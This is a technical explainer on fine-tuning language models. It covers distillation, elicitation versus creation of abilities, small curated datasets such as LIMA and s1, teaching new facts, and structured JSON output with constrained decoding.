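Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, which OpenAI describes, a developer refines a prompt until a large model does the task well, collects its answers, keeps those that meet the developer's criteria, and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. The developer can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token, which provides more information than the teacher's chosen token alone.

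Training on a teacher model's answers is cheap, and one teacher with one prompt is likely to be more consistent than a group of human writers. But the student model may lack the teacher's knowledge, as Schulman warned, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Because this is still SFT, the student also gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

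On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token. Each token then gets a penalty:

penalty = log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

An RL update makes tokens with high penalties less likely. The average penalty over the student's own text is the reverse KL divergence discussed in the first section.

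In the Berlin Wall example, SFT discouraged "In late 1989" more than the false "In October 1989" because the student gave "late" a probability of 0.4 and "October" 0.1. Suppose a teacher gives "late" 0.4 and "October" 0.001. The penalty is then zero if the student writes "late" and log 100, or about 4.6, if it writes "October".

The penalty applies where an answer goes wrong, which may be long before its end. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low probabilities to the phrases that began this line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was likely given what the student had already written.

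Thinking Machines Lab cites these results from the developers of Qwen3, who began with SFT on a teacher's answers and then compared two ways of continuing:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised the student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimates that reaching 70% by further SFT would have taken 9 times as much computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures depend on the estimate that SFT would need 2 million prompts, and nobody did that training run.

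On-policy distillation can also reuse prompts. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to matching its teacher on AIME.

The method needs a teacher that can report probabilities for text it didn't write, and Goh and Mueller note that many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. The student also has to produce useful attempts for the teacher to mark, which is one reason to begin with ordinary SFT. Results may also vary by task. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses research that found the token-by-token signal brittle on long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it remains unclear when the signal helps and when it harms.

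### Answers in the model's own words

A developer without a stronger model can use the model being trained as its own teacher, if there are demonstrations to show it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. The student gets only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves too.

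This works only if the model can use an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when the expert's answer was in its prompt. Its answers with that help also stayed closer to its usual writing than those of a model after SFT on the experts' text. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 with the prompt and 1.26 after SFT.

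The method was especially useful when the expert answers left out the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that included no reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5% | 3,273 |
| SDFT | 43.7% | 4,180 |

SFT made the model worse at the task it was trained on, apparently because imitating short answers made it reason less. In SDFT, the copy of the model that served as teacher could use the same answers and still reason as usual.

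A simpler option is to have the teacher copy rewrite all the answers once and then run ordinary SFT on the results. On the tool-choice task, this did better than SFT on the experts' own text but worse than SDFT. Even training a model on its own answers can do harm. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers freshly sampled from that model, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company thinks this happens because each finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it moves the model away from where it began.

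Self-distillation can also bring back the problem of the doctor and the scan, because the teacher copy has seen something that the student hasn't. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students opened their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. They suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, but it is harder to correct for a fact that the student lacks. If the expert answers in the teacher's prompt come from scans, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on average would still learn to write "broken" for 30% of the patients.

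*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) treats the choice of which parts of a solution to show the teacher copy, and in what form, as a design problem. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) disputes that seeing the solution lets the teacher pass on knowledge, and its full title calls such teachers "thinking switches".

SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and about four times as long. It also needs a fairly capable model. On science questions it beat SFT by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4 points with a 7-billion one, but fell behind with a 3-billion one. Shenfeld and colleagues also struggled to use it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Text from outside has an advantage for a change that large, because it can show behaviour that, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the model would not yet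 reliably produce by itself.

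## Abilities the model already has

Demonstrations can show a model something it already does some of the time or something it has never done. SFT uses the same loss in both cases, but making an occasional success reliable may take a few hundred examples, while teaching a new ability may take hundreds of thousands or not work at all.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate elicitation, which increases the likelihood of a behaviour the model could already produce, from creation, which enables the model to produce a new one.

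A behaviour is within a model's reach if the model can produce it in practice, given limits on sampling, search and training. Li and Liu call the set of such behaviours the model's accessible support. The practical limits matter because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. Li and Liu count kinds of behaviour rather than exact wordings, which matters for long answers. If a model gives each of the 500 tokens in an answer a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact answer about once in 10²³ tries, though it may write an equally good one every time.

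There is no standard way to measure accessible support, and it depends on the budget. A behaviour that turns up once in 5,000 tries is within reach for a company that can pay for the sampling, but perhaps not for a student with one graphics card. Li and Liu's paper is also an argument, with no experiments of its own. Its main use is to separate four situations, or regimes, that call for different kinds of training:

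| Regime | What the base model does | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by demonstrations | Often produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling | SFT, preference training or RL can all make it consistent |
| Rare but reachable | Produces it occasionally over many tries | RL, or SFT on successes picked out by a checker |
| Behind a barrier | Almost never gets through all the steps needed | Search, feedback on intermediate steps, tools |
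| Unsupported | Never produces it | New information, more pretraining or a different model |

A model that rarely completes a task can still produce a correct solution if each step can be checked. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so sampling complete answers is impractical. But if a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, the model needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total. The developer can then use the resulting solution as a demonstration.

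As this example suggests, SFT can help create abilities if the demonstrations come from search, tools or a stronger model. RL may only elicit existing ones if training keeps the model close to where it began. Li and Liu therefore object to experiments that compare RL with SFT without considering where the demonstrations came from. If RL uses a checker to find rare successes, a fair comparison would use successes found in the same way as the training data for SFT.

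### Why a tiny probability is a problem

Li and Liu describe training that stays close to the base model as reweighting its answers:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(−E(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability for answer y to prompt x, and q is the probability after training. The energy E is low for answers that training favours. β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

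In RL, the energy is minus the reward. Suppose good answers earn a reward of 1, bad ones earn 0, and β is 0.2. Before rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of good answers by e⁵, or about 148, and leaves the probability of bad ones unchanged.

| Good answers before training | Good answers after training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% |
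| None | None |

Someone who had seen only one answer per question could mistake the jump from 1% to 60% for a new ability. The lower rows show why reweighting fails as the starting probability falls. A larger reward or a smaller β would raise the multiplier, but a probability of zero would stay zero. In practice, RL becomes ineffective long before the probability reaches zero, because good answers become too rare to sample.

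For SFT, we can work backwards to find the multiplier that would turn the base model's distribution into the experts'. It is p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x), the experts' probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's. If experts give an answer half the time and the model gives it a quarter of the time, the multiplier is 2. If the model gives it only once in a billion tries, the multiplier is 500 million, and it grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. Li and Liu place the boundary between elicitation and creation where the multiplier grows without limit.

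Enough SFT can make a model repeat text that it would never have written, because SFT trains on the given answer whether or not the model would have sampled it, and its updates are strongest on tokens with low probability. But learning to repeat an answer doesn't necessarily give the model the ability to work it out. A model that cannot multiply 20-digit numbers can memorise the product of one pair, but it will still get the next pair wrong. If a model can already multiply but does so unreliably, a demonstration also helps with other pairs, because it makes the model more likely to use a general method.

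### A test to run before fine-tuning

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 0.89 probability of succeeding at least once in ten tries, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has a probability of just under 0.1 of succeeding at least once in a thousand. A developer can therefore learn a lot about what a model can already do from a few samples per task, at a small fraction of the cost of collecting demonstrations.

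The developer needs perhaps 50 realistic tasks and a way to judge success. The prompt should include a few solved examples, since a base model may not attempt a task it can do if the prompt doesn't make the task clear. The developer then samples several answers to each task, changes the examples in the prompt and samples again.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a thorough version of this test to find out which facts a Google model, PaLM 2-S, knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples chosen at random from similar questions. From each prompt they took one answer made of the most likely tokens and 16 sampled answers. They sorted the questions like this:

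| Category | Correct answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer correct with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Correct only in some sampled answers | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% |

A developer who looked only at one answer per question would have missed much of what the model knew.

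Ten failures in a row don't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time will still fail all ten tries on about one task in nine. An average success rate of 20% can also come from a model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more tries will not help it solve any others. And some successes are guesses. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one within a thousand tries 63% of the time.

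If the model succeeds on most tasks some of the time, SFT has a good chance of making it reliable. If examples in the prompt already make it reliable, fine-tuning may save money on long prompts but add little accuracy. If the model never succeeds, the developer should check whether the prompt lacks information, as with the doctor's scan, before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

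In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning models on tens of thousands of examples or more. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested in *LIMA* that most of these examples were unnecessary. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning only has to teach it which of the styles and formats it has seen to use when talking to users. If both claims are true, a small set of good examples should be enough.

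To test this, Zhou and colleagues made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The questions were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

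More data of the same kind did not help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many forum examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers levelled off. Filtering the examples for quality did raise the average rating, by half a point on a six-point scale.

The claim about format has the best support. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model failed to do what the user asked in 15 of its 42 replies across ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training data, 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model how to follow a discussion, so it probably had most of that ability already.

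The experiment is weaker evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from, because many of the prompts asked for advice, recipes or stories, and people can prefer an answer that contains mistakes. People also preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's more than half the time. Zhou and colleagues warn that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

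### Reasoning from a thousand solutions

Mathematics is a harder test for the hypothesis, because a pleasant style doesn't make an answer correct. In early 2025, two groups reported that about a thousand worked solutions were enough to greatly improve a model's mathematics.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes. The resulting model, which did worse than best-of-N in the comparison by Setlur and colleagues, solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, up from 8 before fine-tuning. It solved 17 with budget forcing, in which the software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model checks its work.

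| Model and training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% |
| The same, with 1,000 random examples from the pool | 36.7% |
| The same, with the 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% |
| The same, with all 59,000 examples | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model, with 800,000 examples | 72.6% |

Adding the other 58,000 examples produced one more correct answer, which could easily be chance, and raised the training time from 7 GPU hours to 394. Perhaps the best evidence for elicitation is that many of the selected solutions were wrong. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of them. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning, not particular results. If the model had been learning its mathematics from these solutions, so many errors should have seriously hurt its accuracy.

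Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already present and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from the result that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through its developers' own post-training, and some of the ability that the thousand examples brought out may have come from that.

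Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled up to 64 answers per question from the original model and took the most common one, but this never matched the fine-tuned model's performance. The original model may still have been able to produce the right answers, since a right answer can appear several times in 64 tries without being the most common. Counting the problems it solved at least once would be a better test.

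In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used only 817 examples and reached 57.1% on AIME, compared with 6.5% for an earlier approach that used about a hundred times as much data. They argue that the number of examples needed to elicit reasoning depends less on how hard the problems are than on two conditions. The model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the demonstrations must spell out the reasoning step by step, with enough room for the model to do the same. Even a large collection of brief solutions could fail the second condition.

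The small number is slightly misleading because Ye and colleagues chose the 817 problems from tens of millions. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often. A developer who trained a model on 817 randomly chosen problems might get much worse results, as happened with the random thousand in the s1 experiment.

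The starting model matters as well. As described in the last section, Thinking Machines Lab needed 400,000 prompts to bring an 8-billion-parameter base model to 60% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model also seems to have gained something from its 800,000 examples, though it learned from a different teacher too. A thousand examples can bring out a lot of ability in a well-prepared model, but there is no reason to think they bring out all of it.

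### How much information fine-tuning adds

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean, which Zhou and colleagues left vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with something measurable:

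C(task at score δ | model) = length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of added parameters. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but a very long one otherwise. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the experiments only show that a certain length is enough.

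The program can store training examples in compressed form, so examples the model already gives a high probability take up little space. An answer the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the SFT loss in other units. The answer "In November 1989" had a probability of 0.36 before training, so it would take about 1.5 bits.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, less than 600 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Nobody could fit arithmetic and an understanding of English into 600 bytes, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model's weights. A similar amount of information raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4 for English to French.

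This is strong evidence that pretraining supplies most of what these tasks require. It doesn't show that a short program is always enough. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. That score was 58.4%, compared with 82.8% for the version that its developers had fully post-trained. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the gap.

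Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the critics that the hypothesis requires only that a few examples produce a high score, not the highest possible one. Retraining just the model's output layer does not work well for mathematics, but they reject the argument based on this result because other methods reach better scores with shorter programs. These replies are fair, but the researchers decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count, so it is hard to think of a result that would refute their version of the hypothesis.

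### Facts the model doesn't know

A model can get better at mathematics by using its existing knowledge more carefully, but it can't work out who founded a small company if it has never encountered the founder's name. New facts are therefore the hardest case for SFT, and early results on teaching them were discouraging.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers initially rated the models' answers nearly as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up its confident style but little of its factual accuracy, and had improved little on tasks that the training data did not cover well. The base models were much weaker than today's, and most of the training examples showed no extended reasoning. The success of s1, which also imitated a stronger model, suggests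 that the paper's negative conclusion about imitation was too broad for reasoning, though it may still hold for facts.

Gekhman and colleagues looked at facts directly. After sorting questions by what PaLM 2-S knew, they fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When they stopped training at the point where accuracy on separate questions was highest, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and leaving the unknown ones out made almost no difference. After 50 epochs it had learned everything in the training set, but it now got more of the test questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues summed this up in a formula:

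test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known, and the model has learned all of these but none of the unknown ones, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has learned the unknown facts too, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

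The model did best when trained on facts it had got right with some prompts but not others. With training stopped at the best point, it answered 43.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it had always got right and 37.5% after training on unknown ones. This is to be expected if SFT works mainly by elicitation, since the model has little to learn from examples of things it always does correctly.

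Kaplan and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with a small Qwen model and got a similar result. The model learned about 95% of the new facts. But it then correctly answered only 78% of a separate set of questions whose answers it had known before training, compared with 96% when the training data contained no new facts.

In the same study, two methods limited the damage. The first penalised the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, saved after it had learned the question format. This reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. The second trained only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model still learned how to answer questions but learned only about 1% of the new facts, which would suit a developer who wants to teach only a format.

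The most direct evidence that SFT can add facts comes from *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), in which Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts about things that don't exist, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten ways and fine-tuned eight open models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the sentences. The models never saw the test questions during training, so they couldn't answer correctly just by repeating a memorised answer to a familiar prompt.

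All the model families learned the facts through fine-tuning, although some models learned them more slowly and less completely. Models could recognize a fact before they could recall it. At an intermediate stage, a model could often answer correctly whether Hoibalbali was the cure for the disease but couldn't supply the name itself. More training usually closed this gap, but never for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss alone whether the model could recall the facts yet.

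When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to produce many of the invented facts, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. After training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as true. None of the new training sentences stated that the old answer was wrong.

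These findings are mainly evidence against the impression that SFT can't teach facts at all. They are consistent with the results of Gekhman and colleagues, whose model also learned the new facts in the end. Using ten phrasings of each fact probably helped. The invented names may have helped too, because Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts do much less harm when their names don't resemble those of real things. Davidson and colleagues checked for general damage with related questions about real things, but training on 150 facts about imaginary diseases and politicians is a less demanding test than training on a company's whole product catalogue.

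Repeating a new fact is also less useful than building on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied what allows a model to build on new facts. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe, and fine-tuned models on the animals assigned to some places without explaining the rule. A model that has learned that Paris goes with the crab should work out that Munich does too, if it uses what it knows about continents.

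Across 70 such relations and eleven models, success correlated strongly with how easily a simple classifier could read the original fact from the model's internal state. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model, and still at least 0.70 after Mehri and Schütze allowed for how well the model could recall the facts, how common they were and how much data there was. They did not change how the facts were stored, so this does not prove a cause. But it means the sampling test can be too optimistic, since a model may know which continent Munich is on when asked and still fail to use that fact in learning something new. To find out, a developer has to try fine-tuning on some of the cases and test on the rest.

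### Conflicting advice

In their official guides, Amazon lists domain knowledge among the uses of SFT, while OpenAI advises against using it to add entirely new knowledge. Becker and colleagues agree with OpenAI, arguing that a model needs to see a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and that fine-tuning usually provides too little. They recommend more pretraining on the new material or retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them in the prompt.

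Part of the disagreement may be about what "domain knowledge" means. An insurance company might want a model to use terms such as "excess" and "no-claims discount" correctly and to identify which details matter in a claim. A large model has already been trained on text about insurance, so demonstrations would mostly bring out and organise what it learned from that text. The company might also want the model to give the price of every policy it sells. Both could count as domain knowledge, but only the prices would be entirely new to the model.

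An experiment could settle the remaining questions. Developers could take facts from a real field, use repeated sampling to sort them into known and unknown, and vary how many phrasings of each fact appear in training. They would then test whether the model can recall the facts in new wording and draw conclusions from them. They would also test whether it can still recall them after further training, and count how many old facts it has lost. A second model would answer the same questions by looking up the answers in documents. If the fine-tuned model did as well as the second model without losing many old facts, Amazon's advice would hold for new facts too.

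So far, the evidence favours SFT for the insurance terms and retrieval for the prices. SFT can teach a limited number of facts if each appears in many forms and the developer protects what the model already knows. But prices change, and a model that has learned this year's price may still accept last year's when a customer quotes it.

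## Reliable structured output

Developers often want to feed a model's output into other programs, such as an accounting system or a calendar. These programs need the data in a fixed layout, usually JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data with a field name. Developers can use SFT to teach a model the layout, but software can now enforce most of it without training. Demonstrations are still useful for the parts that software can't enforce.

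### Four levels of success

Suppose a company receives an invoice that says "Total due: £1,250". Its schema asks for an object with two fields: the total, which must be a number, and the currency, which must be text. A model might produce any of these:

| Output | Parses? | Matches the schema? | Right values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"total": 1,250, "currency": "GBP"}` | No | No | – |
| `{"total": "1250", "currency": "GBP"}` | Yes | No | – |
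| `{"total": 1, "currency": "GBP"}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"total": 1250, "currency": "GBP"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first output is unreadable because JSON doesn't allow a comma inside a number. The second is readable, but the quotation marks turn the total into text. The third passes both automatic checks but records a debt of one pound, a mistake that only a comparison with the invoice would reveal.

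Models often write JSON to call a tool, and a program then carries out an action using the values. A call made at the wrong time can do harm even if its values are correct. If the supplier's email was only a reminder about an invoice already in the accounts, a call that records the invoice again could lead the company to pay twice.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure:

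1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid.
2. After each token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and the model picks from the rest.

The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so each allowed token gets

p_constrained(token) = p(token) / total probability of all allowed tokens

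Suppose the model has written `{"total": ` and gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.6, "1" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The total must be a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark. The probability of "1" rises to 0.75 and that of "2" to 0.25. The model can no longer make the mistake in the second row of the table.

The model can still make the mistake in the third row, and masking can even cause it. Suppose the model is copying "1,250" from the invoice and has written the "1". It then writes a comma, which the grammar allows because a comma also separates fields. After the comma, the grammar allows only the name of the next field, so the model can't finish the number and the total stays at 1. Without the mask, the model would have written the unreadable first row, and the accounting software would have rejected it.

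OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth, such as a web page whose sections contain further sections. Some other systems use finite state machines, which are simpler but can't keep track of unlimited nesting.

### Why 93% was not enough

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas. On OpenAI's own benchmark, the model's output matched the schema 93% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an earlier GPT-4 model. Adding constrained decoding raised the figure to 100%.

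A 7% failure rate is a serious problem for software that makes many calls. If each call succeeds 93% of the time, independently of the others, ten calls all succeed only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). At 99% per call, all ten succeed 90% of the time. For all ten to succeed 99% of the time, each would have to succeed 99.9% of the time, so training would have to eliminate about 69 of every 70 failures.

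Software can detect output that breaks the schema and retry the call. If each call gets one retry and failures are independent, ten calls would all succeed about 95% of the time. The real rate may be lower, because a model that gets a schema wrong once may well get it wrong again.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit halfway through an object. OpenAI supports only some features of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, and warns that the values in the output can still be wrong.

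With a hard guarantee, developers don't need demonstrations to teach brackets, required fields, data types or a fixed list of allowed values, but the model still has to learn from somewhere what to put in the fields. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) reported that constrained decoding produced incoherent output when the prompt didn't describe the format, so they excluded that configuration from their experiments.

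### Speed and coverage

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six constrained decoding systems on about 10,000 schemas from real software. They measured how often each system accepted a schema and then produced an object that matched it. Some of the results were:

| System | Function calls | GitHub schemas with 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas with 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
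| Model alone | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the first three because it uses OpenAI's own model, while they use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's scores are low mostly because it rejected many schemas. It rejected 91% of the largest schemas in the table, but its output matched all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more schemas but sometimes let invalid output through. Developers should therefore check that a system fully supports their schema before relying on it.

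Constrained decoding can also be faster than ordinary generation. Guidance took a median of about 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the model alone, because it filled in text that the schema already determined, such as field names. Two other systems, Outlines and Llama.cpp, took 27 to 47 milliseconds. Guidance came out best on most measures, but Geng and colleagues publish the benchmark through the Guidance project.

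### Valid objects with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models on filling in schemas from text, images and audio. The models received the images as machine-read text and the audio as transcripts, so the test didn't depend on their ability to process either directly. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference answer.

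| Source | Records | Best model | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% |

On text, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched it almost every time, but only 48.6% of its objects were entirely correct. In one record from a meeting, a model wrote that the target market was people aged "25 to 35" instead of 15 to 35, an error no schema check could catch.

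The audio figure makes extraction look worse than it is. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong if the reference says "American", and it compares lists position by position, so a model that leaves out the first item is marked wrong on every later item. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on audio under a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning where they could and minimised it elsewhere, which may have lowered scores most on long meetings. They work for a company that sells extraction software, and its model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth in their overall ranking.

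Singh and colleagues tested three models on audio with and without schema enforcement, and enforcement changed value accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 points.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, show what happens to the errors instead. They had 22 models extract data from 995 emails, with the schema and an example in the prompt, and then repeated the test with the schema enforced as well. These are the totals across all models:

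| Result | Schema in prompt only | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct objects | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Complete failures | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Enforcement almost eliminated complete failures, many of which came from one family of small models, but it didn't increase the number of correct objects. Many outputs that would have failed visibly now had wrong values, as in the invoice example. A company that relied on failed parses to find difficult emails would need another way to find them after turning enforcement on.

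### Whether formats harm reasoning

Enforcing a format might also make the answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats did more harm. *Say What You Mean*, Kurt's response from a company that sells constrained decoding software, attributed these results to poor prompts and unfair comparisons. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a separate re-examination, calls his rebuttal compelling but, as its title shows, still raises the concern.

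Geng and colleagues reran three of the disputed reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts. Constrained decoding did not lower scores and sometimes raised them. On the GSM8K math problems, the score rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the decoding system.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Better decoding software could therefore recover less than a third of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy from the request alone, so it seems developers can train models to avoid the problem.

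The size of the loss depends on the model and on how much the schema requires. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve hard mathematics problems while filling in a long JSON form that covered the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form. With the form, GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7% to 52.5%.

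Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model. The results probably differ because Fan used a long form, since much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of space. GPT-4o mini's loss remained even with four times as much space. But when Fan asked it only for valid JSON, with no particular fields, the loss was 9 points and not statistically significant. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

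Accuracy fell most when Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a tool call. It dropped from 60% to 10% because the model wrote only the call, with no reasoning before it. A model that has to write its answer first can't use reasoning that comes later. Geng and colleagues may have found no harm because their schema put a field for reasoning before the field for the answer.

Letting the model reason first and format afterwards recovers most of the loss. Fan recovered 80% of it for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini this way, and Lee and colleagues found much the same for open-weight models. A method by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) does both steps in a single response. It leaves the model unconstrained until it writes a trigger token, then enforces the format.

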